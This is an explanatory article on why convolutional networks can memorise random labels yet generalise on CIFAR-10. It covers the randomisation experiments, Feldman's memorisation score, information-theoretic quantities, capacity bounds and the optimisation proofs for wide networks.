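# Why convolutional networks fit random labels and overfit CIFAR-10, and whether information-based regularisers prevent it

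## What do overfitting, memorisation and information mean here?

Overfitting occurs when a model fits features of its training examples that do not hold for new data, and so performs worse on new data. Statisticians traditionally expected the risk to grow with the number of adjustable parameters, because a model with enough of them can match any data, including noise. Convolutional neural networks, a standard tool for classifying images, often have far more parameters than training examples. By this reasoning they should be prone to overfitting, yet they often classify new images well.

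A convolutional network can fit its training images perfectly when their labels are random, yet the same network predicts new images well when trained on the real labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) set out the best-known form of this puzzle in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. Some researchers have claimed that the variational information bottleneck, a training method that limits how much a network's internal representation retains about each image, makes overfitting on the CIFAR-10 image collection "essentially" disappear and greatly improves accuracy.

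### The network and the data

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue intensities. A convolutional layer slides small filters across this grid. Each filter is a block of weights covering an area such as 3 by 3 pixels, and at every position the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. Because the layer uses the same filter at every position, a filter that detects vertical edges can detect them anywhere in the image. The layer then applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero, and passes the result to the next layer, whose filters combine these patterns into larger ones. The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Attri and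 Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, used a typical small network with three convolutional layers of 128, 256 and 512 filters, a further layer of 1,024 units, and an output of ten probabilities.

Training adjusts the weights, which start out random, to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For one image, this loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is zero when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is one half, and about 2.30 when p is one tenth. Stochastic gradient descent picks a small random batch of training images (Attri and Guth use 128), computes how the average loss on that batch would change with each weight, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers that loss. It then repeats this with another batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and a network usually needs dozens or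 more.

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton built CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images, a noisy collection of 80 million small pictures gathered from internet search engines. They paid students to select and label the images by hand. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of equal size: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000. The test set contains 1,000 images from each class, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 10%.

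Training error is the share of training images that the network misclassifies, and test error is the same share for the test images. The quantity of real interest is the error over all the images that the network might meet, which Hardt and Recht (2021), in their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call the risk. Test error estimates it. With 10,000 test images, chance alone moves an accuracy near 90% by only about 0.6 percentage points either way. Hardt and Recht define the generalisation gap as the risk minus the training error, which rearranges to

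risk = training error + generalisation gap.

They call this identity tautological but important. Once the training error reaches zero, the generalisation gap equals the error on new images.

A small gap does not by itself show that a network is good. A network that guesses at random misclassifies 90% of both the training and test images, so its gap is zero. A network that fits every training image and misclassifies 7% of the test images has a gap of 7 points but is far more useful. It also matters whether the gap is measured in error or in loss. If a network becomes more confident in its existing mistakes, its test cross-entropy rises while its test error stays the same.

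### Three uses of "overfitting"

Researchers often use "overfitting" to mean the gap between training and test accuracy. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) call this gap "training set overfitting" in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*. By this measure, almost every modern network overfits CIFAR-10. The deep networks in their study usually reached 100% accuracy on the training images and about 80% to 97% on the test images.

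Textbooks tend to draw a U-shaped curve instead. As a model becomes more complex, test error first falls and then rises, while training error keeps falling. Test error can follow the same curve over the course of training, in which case it helps to stop early. Hardt and Recht think the U-shaped curve bears little resemblance to what practitioners observe, and a recent experiment suggests that test error in large networks may not follow it over training time either. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images of 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels and 1,400 automobiles with random labels. They measured the error on new cats and dogs as the networks gradually fitted the automobiles. This error eventually rose in small or shallow models. It hardly rose in the larger, deeper convolutional networks, which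 reached their best test performance after fitting all 1,400 random labels.

A whole research field can also overfit. If thousands of researchers keep whichever designs score best on the same 10,000 test images, their designs may suit the quirks of those images. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists this among the common criticisms of benchmarks. Recht and colleagues tested whether it had happened with CIFAR-10. They collected about 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran 30 existing models on them. Every model's accuracy dropped. VGG and ResNet, two widely used families of convolutional networks, went from about 93% to about 85%.

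Despite this drop, the ranking of the models barely changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.6 extra points on the new one. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old images, the gains of the newest models should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to small differences between the two sets of images. A follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), found the same pattern, with each extra point on the old test set matched by 1.7 on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, a larger image collection. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than one hundred Kaggle competitions, found little evidence of substantial overfitting from test set reuse. The standard CIFAR-10 test set therefore seems a fair way to rank methods, even if the accuracies themselves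 carry over poorly to new images.

### Memorisation

Memorisation concerns single examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined it through a comparison. Train on the full training set S many times, with different random starting weights, and record how often the finished model gives image xᵢ its training label yᵢ. Then take that one example out, train many times again, and record how often the model still produces the label. The memorisation score is the difference:

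mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S without example i],

where h is the trained model. Suppose that CIFAR-10 contains a frog which an annotator labelled "truck" by mistake. Networks that train on it might answer "truck" 99% of the time, and networks that do not might answer "truck" 1% of the time, for a score of 0.98. An ordinary frog might get 99% and 96%, and score 0.03, because the other frogs are enough to teach the label. With a random label, the rest of the data gives a one-in-ten chance of being right, so a network that fits it scores about 0.9 on average. As Feldman and Zhang (2020) put it in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, memorising is the only way to fit a label that the other examples do not predict.

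Feldman notes that the memorisation score, averaged over training sets and examples, equals the expected generalisation gap. This is because the score's first term averages to the accuracy on training images, and its second to the accuracy on images left out of training. Strictly, the second term refers to a training set that is one image smaller, but this hardly matters with 50,000 images. A large gap therefore implies a good deal of memorisation.

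Memorisation does not necessarily make predictions worse, and it can reduce test error. Feldman argues that many images belong to rare types, such as a bird from an unusual angle, with perhaps a single example in the training set. A network may need to memorise that example to classify similar test images correctly. No algorithm can tell from one example whether it represents a rare type or is a useless outlier, so an algorithm that memorises the useful examples must memorise outliers too. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's automobiles are a different case because their labels contained nothing useful to learn, but memorising them did large networks little visible harm. Tuning a field's network designs to a test set is different from memorisation, because the networks never train on the test labels.

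### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone looks at it. If a label Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y).

Information is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2, with 1 nat ≈ 1.44 bits (McAllester, 2023, lecture slides *Some Information Theory*). When all ten CIFAR-10 classes are equally likely, a label carries ln 10 = 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits. This is the maximum for a ten-way label, because entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. A network that assigns 10% to every class also has a cross-entropy loss of 2.30 nats, so this value is a useful reference on a loss curve for a network that has learned nothing.

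The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)].

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z),

where H(Y|Z) is the entropy of Y that remains, on average, once Z is known.

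For example, a set of pictures is half cats and half dogs, and a crude detector Z outputs "cat" or "dog" and is right 90% of the time for either animal. Before the detector runs, the entropy of the label is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. After it outputs "cat", the probabilities of cat and dog are 0.9 and 0.1, so the remaining entropy is 0.325 nats, and it is the same after "dog". The mutual information between detector and label is therefore 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits.

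KL divergence gives the same number. The divergence of (0.9, 0.1) from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, which is also 0.368. The two agree because mutual information is always the average KL divergence of the distribution after an observation from the distribution before it. Reversing the two distributions changes the divergence to 0.511. The mutual information would be zero for a detector that was right only half the time, and 0.693 nats, all the information in the label, for a perfect one.

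### Information in a representation and information in the weights

A network contains information in its activations and in its weights, and these two kinds of information are easily confused. Given an image X, each layer produces a set of numbers, its activations, which form a representation Z of the image. The information in the representation, I(Z;X), is how much Z reveals about which image went in. Training on a dataset D produces the weights w. The information in the weights, I(w;D), is how much they reveal about which training set produced them. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) describes the weights as a representation of past data and the activations as a representation of data the network has not yet seen.

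The weights can hold far more information about the training labels than the representation Z holds about an image. If a network has fitted random labels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, anyone with the images and the weights can run it and recover every label. The weights must therefore contain at least 50,000 × 2.30 nats of information about those labels, which is about 115,000 nats or 21 kilobytes. But if Z is just the class the network predicts, it has ten possible values and can carry at most 2.30 nats about any image. So a network can memorise every training label even when its representation is about as compressed as a useful one can be.

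Because a trained network is a deterministic function, the mutual information between an image and its continuous-valued activations can be infinite. Adding noise to the activations is one way to avoid this. For the weights, Achille and colleagues measure how much noise can be added before the training loss suffers, reasoning that a weight that tolerates a lot of noise holds little information about the task. They also derived a bound showing that keeping both the training loss and the information in the weights low limits what the activations retain about new images beyond what the task needs. Compressing the activations does not similarly limit the information in the weights.

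## What happens when a convolutional network is trained on random labels?

A convolutional network fits random labels if it is large enough and trains for long enough. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, and standard convolutional networks still learned essentially every label. On the test images, the networks did no better than guessing.

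### The randomisation test

The experiment adapts the randomisation test, a statistical method that checks whether a result still holds after the data are scrambled. Zhang and colleagues trained each network design once on the true data and once on a copy in which every label was a random draw from the ten classes. The random labels were fixed, so a dog image labelled "airplane" kept that label in every epoch. The images, the network, the optimiser and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step) stayed the same.

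Nothing in the scrambled copy can help a network classify new images, so comparing the two runs is a way to check theories of generalisation. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) explained this check in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, which republished their paper with a survey of later work. If a property of networks has the same value in both runs, it cannot be the reason why networks generalise, because only one of the two networks does.

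The 2016 experiments used six versions of the data:

- **True labels:** the original images and labels.
- **Partly corrupted labels:** each label has a probability p of being swapped for a random class.
- **Random labels:** every label is random.
- **Shuffled pixels:** one random rearrangement of the pixel positions, the same for every training and test image.
- **Random pixels:** a different random rearrangement for each image.
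- **Gaussian noise:** random pixel values from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the original images.

The last three change the images instead of the labels. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the labels predictable but breaks up the local patterns, such as edges, that small filters detect. Shuffling each image differently preserves only its mix of colours, and replacing the pixels with Gaussian noise removes that too.

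Zhang and colleagues tested two convolutional designs on CIFAR-10: a small version of Inception, which runs 1 by 1 and 3 by 3 filters side by side, and a small version of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They also tested multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no filters and connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. For the random-label runs, they switched off the usual explicit regularisers: weight decay, dropout and data augmentation. The table compares these runs with runs on true labels, also without regularisers.

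| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100% | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
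| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Replacing the true labels with random ones, with nothing else changed, raised small Inception's generalisation gap from about 14 percentage points to about 90. Small Inception has about 33 parameters per training image. AlexNet missed only about 90 of its 50,000 random labels. Fitting random labels requires neither batch normalisation, which rescales the activations within each batch, nor convolution, since the MLPs fitted them too. The networks also fitted the data when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random pixels or Gaussian noise.

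ImageNet is a harder test, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. Without regularisers, the full-sized Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the random labels, about 1.2 million. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, against 0.1% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned the hyperparameters for random labels, and thought some tuning might bring the fit to 100%. With regularisers, the network still fitted around 90% of the labels.

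### Training time and partial corruption

Random labels slow training only modestly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, fully random labels took at most about four times as long to fit as true ones. The loss takes longer to start falling because at first the labels have no relation to anything the network computes from the images. But the labels are the same in every epoch, so after several passes the network begins to fit them and then converges quickly.

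Attri and Guth measured a similar slowdown. They counted the epochs a fairly wide convolutional network needed to reach 95% training accuracy, and summarised the results with a curve for each type of data. For the full 50,000 images, the curves give about 12 epochs with true labels, 36 with random labels and 31 with random pixels. Learning-rate schedules complicate such comparisons. Zhang and colleagues lowered the rate by 5% every epoch, so a network that starts fitting late has to do so with smaller steps. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses constant learning rates in its random-label runs for this reason. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) also trains a six-layer convolutional network on random labels at a fixed rate, stopping at 99.9% training accuracy, so a falling rate is not essential to the fit.

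A network fits random pixels sooner than real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because random-pixel images are easier to tell apart. Two photographs of frogs share colours and textures, so a network that must label one "ship" and the other "cat" has to find some small difference between them. Two images of noise have little in common, so almost any feature separates them. Attri and Guth also found that networks fit random pixels sooner, but random pixels required wider networks than random labels did, and training on them was sometimes unstable. With one run for each setting, the difference between 31 and 36 epochs is weak evidence of a difference in speed.

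Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on partly corrupted labels, replacing each label with a random class with probability p. When p is one half, 45% of the labels are wrong, because one random draw in ten gives the correct class. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but their test error rose steadily with p and approached 90%, the error rate of guessing. At intermediate levels, the networks still learned whatever pattern remained in the labels, while fitting the corrupted ones by what Zhang and colleagues call "brute-force". Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found little increase in test error in large networks, but their main experiment tested only cats and dogs, whose labels were correct, whereas Zhang and colleagues corrupted the labels of every class they tested.

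### Newer networks

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) closely reproduced the result in *How Local Is Local Enough?*. They trained ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs without weight decay or augmentation. They shuffled the true labels among the images, which keeps the classes equal in size. One version of the network used ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, and the other used a smoother alternative called GELU. With shuffled labels, both reached 100% training accuracy and 10.5% test accuracy. With true labels, they scored 85.4% and 85.3% on the test images, close to small Inception's result a decade earlier.

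The same researchers also took three networks that others had trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on 1,000 images with shuffled labels, a much easier task than fitting a million random labels from scratch. ResNet-50 fitted all 1,000 labels after 17 epochs, ConvNeXt-T (a more modern convolutional network) after 11, and ViT-S/16 after 8. ViT-S/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another without relying on convolutional layers. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) repeated both of the original experiments, with AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and Inception V3 on ImageNet, but left out random-label runs for ResNet-50 and a larger vision transformer because of the computation required.

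Some networks do not fully fit random labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tests MLPs, small convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18 on labels shuffled to varying degrees, and some of its models did not reach 99% training accuracy within 500 epochs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that an LSTM, a network for sequences, also failed to fit fully because it lacked the capacity to memorise all its data.

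Attri and Guth measured this limit by varying the width of their networks and the number of images. The width needed to fit random labels grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the number of weights needed grew a little more slowly than the number of images.

### Why the classical bounds become empty

Before these experiments, the standard explanation of generalisation relied on limiting the model class, the set of all functions that a network design can produce. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that if the class is not too flexible and there are enough training examples, every function in it has a training error close to its error on new data. This guarantee, called uniform convergence, holds whichever function the training algorithm picks. The number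 of examples needed depends on the capacity of the class, meaning its flexibility in fitting any possible set of labels.

Rademacher complexity is a measure of capacity that closely resembles the random-label test. Take n images x₁, …, xₙ and two classes, written +1 and −1. Toss a fair coin for each image to get random signs σ₁, …, σₙ. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a model class H is

R̂(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ],

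where E is the average over the coin tosses (strictly, the maximum is a supremum). Each product σᵢh(xᵢ) is +1 if the function h matches the coin and −1 if it does not, so the expression in brackets equals twice the best achievable accuracy, minus one. If H contains a single function, that function matches half the coins on average, and the complexity is 0. If the best function in H typically matches 55% of the coins, the complexity is 0.1. If H can match every coin, the complexity is 1, the highest possible value.

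Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard bound that follows from this. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, every function h in the class satisfies

risk(h) ≤ training error(h) + R̂(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

For 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.018. If a network fits its training data perfectly and the complexity of its class is 0.1, the bound guarantees an error of at most about 12% on new images. If the complexity is 1, the bound is about 102%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

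The random-label runs put large networks in the second position. The runs used ten classes, but Zhang and colleagues expect the same outcome with two, and the 2021 version of their paper applies the argument to the loss, which covers any number of classes. The argument still holds if training misses the best function in the class, because the trained network gives a lower bound on the maximum in the formula, and that bound is already close to 1.

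The bound is still not useful if the class includes only the functions that stochastic gradient descent can reach, because gradient descent with its usual settings found functions that fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues call the size of this smaller class the effective capacity of the network. A useful bound would require restricting the class further, for example by limiting the size of the weights, but Zhang and colleagues judged that the bounds of this kind available in 2016 did not explain the results either.

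The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, another measure of capacity, is the largest number of points that a model class can label in every possible way. A theorem in the 2016 paper shows that even a simple two-layer network can fit any labels if it has enough weights, but fitting one random labelling of 50,000 images does not prove that a network could fit all the others. A VC bound on the generalisation gap depends only on the model class and the number of examples, and it has to hold for any labels, including random ones. Small Inception has a gap of 90 points on random labels, so no such bound for it can be lower than about 90 points, even for true labels, where the actual gap is 14 points.

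Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm rather than the model class. An algorithm is uniformly stable if, for any training set, replacing one example barely changes the loss on any image. This would guarantee a small gap between training and test loss, but the condition must also hold when the labels are random. A network that fits random labels gets a training image's label right, but if that image is replaced and the network is retrained, it can only guess the label and is wrong about nine times in ten. An algorithm that can fit random labels therefore cannot be uniformly stable enough to give a useful bound. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why an earlier stability bound for stochastic gradient descent, by Hardt, Recht and Singer, allowed only a very few passes over the data for models such as neural networks. Weaker forms of stability take the data into account,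 but the weakest is equivalent to bounding the gap itself, and researchers have found it hard to use.

These arguments rule out any bound that has the same value for true and random labels. A bound that depends on the labels, or on the weights that training finds, can be small for a network trained on true labels and large for one trained on random labels. By 2021, researchers had derived many tighter bounds, including PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to algorithms that produce a probability distribution over weights instead of a single setting. Zhang and colleagues noted this progress but still thought a full mathematical account would be challenging. In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) asked what a network's training performance reveals about its test performance, and wrote that the 2016 experiments showed the answer could be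 "nothing at all." That is true of training accuracy alone, which is 100% with both true and random labels.

In these experiments, gradient descent fits the training set perfectly almost as easily when the labels are random, and so unrelated to the images, as when they are correct. Whatever makes these networks easy to train therefore cannot fully explain why they generalise.

### Random labels compared with true labels

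A network that can memorise its whole training set may memorise much less of it when the labels are true. Estimated from its generalisation gaps, small Inception's average memorisation score is about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. With true labels, memorisation also varies between images. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports skewed memorisation scores for ResNet-18 and two vision transformers on CIFAR-10, each with a long tail of highly memorised images. The transformers memorised slightly less than ResNet-18.

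Networks trained on random labels also behave differently on new images from those trained on true labels. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on the test images they grew more confident and disagreed more with one another as training went on. Networks trained on true labels mostly agreed on the test images. True labels seem to lead different networks towards a common solution, whereas with random labels the predictions for new images depend on the starting weights.

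For each class of images, Khaitan and Banerjee recorded how often each connection in a layer made a large contribution, then used the KL divergence to measure how much these patterns differed between classes. In Inception V3, the average divergence was 0.008 before training, 0.012 after training on random labels and 0.365 after training on true labels. The small divergence with random labels is unsurprising, because those labels don't depend on whether an image shows a penguin or a cheeseburger. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the study trained only the random-label network and used a publicly available network for the true labels.

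Szymkowiak and colleagues found that networks trained on true and shuffled labels also respond differently to small changes in an image. They added random noise to test images and compared the shift in the network's internal representation with the shift that its derivative predicts. In ResNet-18 trained on true labels, the representation moved further than predicted at some noise levels for 85% of images with ReLU and 92% with GELU. With shuffled labels, this happened for none of the images. But the effect persisted in the three ImageNet networks they fine-tuned on shuffled labels. It therefore seems to depend on how a network was first trained, and a network that shows it may still have memorised labels.

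Networks trained on true labels keep a lot of information about individual images. Becker and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with true labels and also gave each training image a random label. As the network trained, they trained a single extra layer to predict the random labels from its final representation, without letting those labels influence the main network. By the end of training, the layer got about 70% of them right. As a control, they trained the same kind of layer on a main network frozen at its random starting weights. That layer could not fit the random labels, so training on true labels had made individual images easier to tell apart. The result shows that a representation can support good predictions and still carry enough detail to identify particular training images. This is different from memorising labels, because the main network never learned the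 random ones.

Attri and Guth found that networks needed fewer epochs to fit random labels as the training set grew. According to their fitted curve, a network needed about 59 epochs to reach 95% accuracy on 3,125 images, but 36 on 50,000. If the network stored each label separately, the number of epochs would not depend on how many other images there were. A larger training set also means more weight updates in each epoch, which could account for the drop. But the number of epochs still fell when they increased the batch size and learning rate together to keep the updates per epoch roughly constant. They did not identify the cause.

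## Why can a convolutional network fit labels that have no pattern?

A convolutional network can fit random labels because it has more than enough capacity to memorise them, and gradient descent can find weights that do so. Neither condition requires the labels to have a pattern. When only some of the labels are random, a network usually learns the pattern first and memorises the exceptions later.

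### Room for the labels

Random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images contain about 166,000 bits, or 3.32 bits each. Small Inception has 1.6 million parameters, so it would have to store only about 0.1 bit in each to hold all the labels. A computer normally stores each parameter as a 32-bit number, so the network takes up about 53 million bits, more than 300 times the size of the labels.

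To fit random labels, a network needs nonlinear layers as well as enough parameters. A stack of linear layers computes only a linear function of the 3,072 numbers in an image, however many layers and parameters it has, and a linear function cannot match arbitrary labels on 50,000 images.

### A two-layer network that fits any labels

A single layer of ReLU units removes this limit. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any n target values on any n distinct points in d dimensions. The network computes

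c(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·z − bⱼ, 0),

where the d weights in a project the input z onto a line, and each of the n hidden units has a threshold bⱼ and an output weight wⱼ. The proof chooses these weights in three steps:

1. **Project the points onto a line.** Choose a direction a that sends the n points to n different positions. Almost any direction works, because two points coincide only if a is exactly perpendicular to the line between them. Number the positions in order, x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.
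2. **Interleave the thresholds.** Place one threshold just before each point, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. Unit j then outputs zero for every point before xⱼ and a positive number for xⱼ and every later point.
3. **Solve for the output weights.** The network must output the target yᵢ at point i, which gives n linear equations. The first equation contains only w₁, the second only w₁ and w₂, and so on, so they can be solved one at a time. Each new weight has the coefficient xᵢ − bᵢ, which is positive, so a solution always exists.

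For example, take the points (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2) with targets 1, 0 and 1. The direction a = (1, 1) sends them to positions 1, 2 and 3, and thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 fit between them. The equations are

0.5w₁ = 1,

1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0,

2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1,

and the solution is w₁ = 2, w₂ = −6, w₃ = 10. The network has 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 weights. If the third target changes from 1 to 0, only w₃ changes, from 10 to 8. Each unit corrects whatever the earlier units produce at its own point, so it makes no difference whether the targets follow a rule. Nothing constrains the output between the points. At position 2.5 this network outputs −2, although every target is 0 or 1.

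For CIFAR-10, with the class numbers 0 to 9 as targets, the formula gives 2 × 50,000 + 3,072 = 103,072 weights, about one sixteenth as many as small Inception has. The hidden layer would need 50,000 units, but Zhang and colleagues also describe a network of depth k in which each layer fits the points in one interval of the line, which reduces the width to the order of n/k.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training is unlikely to find these particular ones. Some of the 50,000 positions would lie very close together, so the output weights would have to be very large to separate them.

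### Why shared filters do not prevent fitting

A convolutional network can memorise arbitrary labels even though each filter uses the same weights everywhere in every image. *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs* (Nguyen and Hein, 2017) proves this for networks with a wide enough convolutional layer, where width is the number of filters multiplied by the number of positions where each filter is applied. If the layer's width is at least the number of training images, some choice of filters and biases makes the images' feature vectors linearly independent. No image's feature vector is then a weighted sum of the others, so a final linear layer can give every image any output.

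Sharing a filter across positions reduces the number of parameters but not the number of activations. The filter covers different pixels at each position, so it produces a different number there, and the next layer can give each number its own weight. A 3 by 3 filter fits inside a 32 by 32 image at 30 × 30 = 900 positions. With 56 filters, the layer produces 50,400 activations, just enough for the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. The filters have only 56 × 27 = 1,512 weights. Adding a bias and an output weight for each activation brings the total to about 102,000 parameters for a single output. An ordinary fully connected layer of similar width would need more than 150 million.

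The theorem has two conditions that real networks and images may not meet. Nguyen and Hein let every activation have its own bias, whereas a standard convolutional layer uses one bias per filter. They also require that no two images share an identical patch. Images with plain backgrounds could violate this, but tiny random changes to the pixels would fix it.

A network can fit its training data without a layer this wide. In Nguyen and Hein's list of ImageNet networks, VGG and Inception V3 have a layer wider than the number of training images, roughly 1.2 million, but ResNet and GoogLeNet do not. Nguyen and Hein also trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using 60,000 training images with correct labels. There, 89 filters in the first layer satisfy the theorem's condition, and the features were linearly independent with that many filters, but 30 filters were enough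 for zero training error.

### Why gradient descent finds a fit

A network's training loss is not convex, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck at a poor solution. A short calculation shows why this need not happen in a very wide network. Suppose that the network has one output, and let r be the list of its n errors on the training images, each the output minus the target. Let J be the table of derivatives, with one row per image and one column per weight. For the squared loss ½Σrᵢ², a gradient step of size η changes the weights by −ηJᵀr. To a first approximation, the errors become

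r_new = (I − ηK)r, where K = JJᵀ.

The entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much a step on image j changes the output for image i. If the smallest eigenvalue of K is λ > 0 and the step size η is small enough, each step multiplies the size of the errors by at most 1 − ηλ. With ηλ = 0.001, the errors at least halve every 693 steps. The labels affect the starting errors but not K, so this argument holds for any labels.

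The smallest eigenvalue is positive when the rows of J are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as images. For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, Nguyen and Hein proved that almost any random choice of filters makes the features of a wide enough layer linearly independent. The derivatives with respect to the last layer's weights are these features, so the rows of J are independent too. A network can therefore have the features it needs to fit arbitrary labels before training starts. Nguyen and Hein left open whether the features are also independent with ReLU.

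The calculation is only reliable while K stays roughly constant. In a very wide network, many units contribute to each output, so the outputs can change a lot while each weight moves very little. This is why proofs tend to assume enormous widths. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that gradient descent from random starting weights reaches zero training loss in three kinds of network. A fully connected network needs a width that is polynomial in the number of images, multiplied by a factor exponential in depth. Residual networks avoid the exponential factor, and convolutional residual networks need a width that is polynomial in the number of images, patches and layers. Even if the polynomial were only the square of the number of images, the required width for CIFAR-10 would be 2.5 billion. By contrast, the width that Attri and Guth's networks needed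 to fit random labels grew as about the 0.4 power of the number of images.

Other proofs narrow the difference or take a different route:

- Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, need the number of parameters to grow only in proportion to the number of training examples. They also show that no guarantee of this kind can do better, apart from a logarithmic factor. This brings the theory close to networks of ordinary size.
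- *Overparameterization of deep ResNet* (2021) lets both the depth and the width go to infinity and studies how the distribution of weights evolves. Under certain conditions, the limiting process reaches zero loss. For technical reasons, the proof uses a regularised version of the loss.
- Nguyen and Hein study the shape of the loss instead of the path of the algorithm. If one layer is at least as wide as the number of images, and the next is fully connected, nearly every point where the gradient vanishes has zero loss.

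Nguyen and Hein argue that the gradient at the layer after the wide one is at least as large as the training error multiplied by several factors, including the smallest singular value of the feature matrix. This value is positive when the features are independent, so the gradient cannot vanish while any error remains. But in their MNIST network with 89 filters, the singular value was about 0.00000002, so the guaranteed minimum gradient could be far too small to be useful. The result also assumes squared loss, smooth activation functions, no max-pooling and layers that never get wider after the wide one. The analysis does not cover cross-entropy, because a network that classifies every image correctly can keep lowering that loss by scaling up its scores, without reaching a minimum.

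These proofs make the experimental result less surprising, but they do not fully explain it for the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained. One of these networks, Small Inception, used ReLU, was trained on batches of images with a cross-entropy loss, and was far narrower than most of the proofs require.

### Patterns before noise

The same equation may explain why a network learns shared patterns before individual exceptions. Suppose that 100 frog images have similar derivatives, so that a training step on one image changes the output for each of the others half as much as it changes the output for that image. The entries of K for these images are then 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else. An error that all 100 frogs share has the eigenvalue 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, while differences between the frogs have the eigenvalue 0.5, so the shared error shrinks about 100 times as fast. The error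 from a random label on one frog is mostly a difference from the other frogs, so the network fits that label late.

Deep linear networks, whose training is easier to analyse, learn in a similar order. According to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), they first learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs, which correspond to large singular values, and memorise noise late in training. This can only partly explain how real networks behave, because they are not linear.

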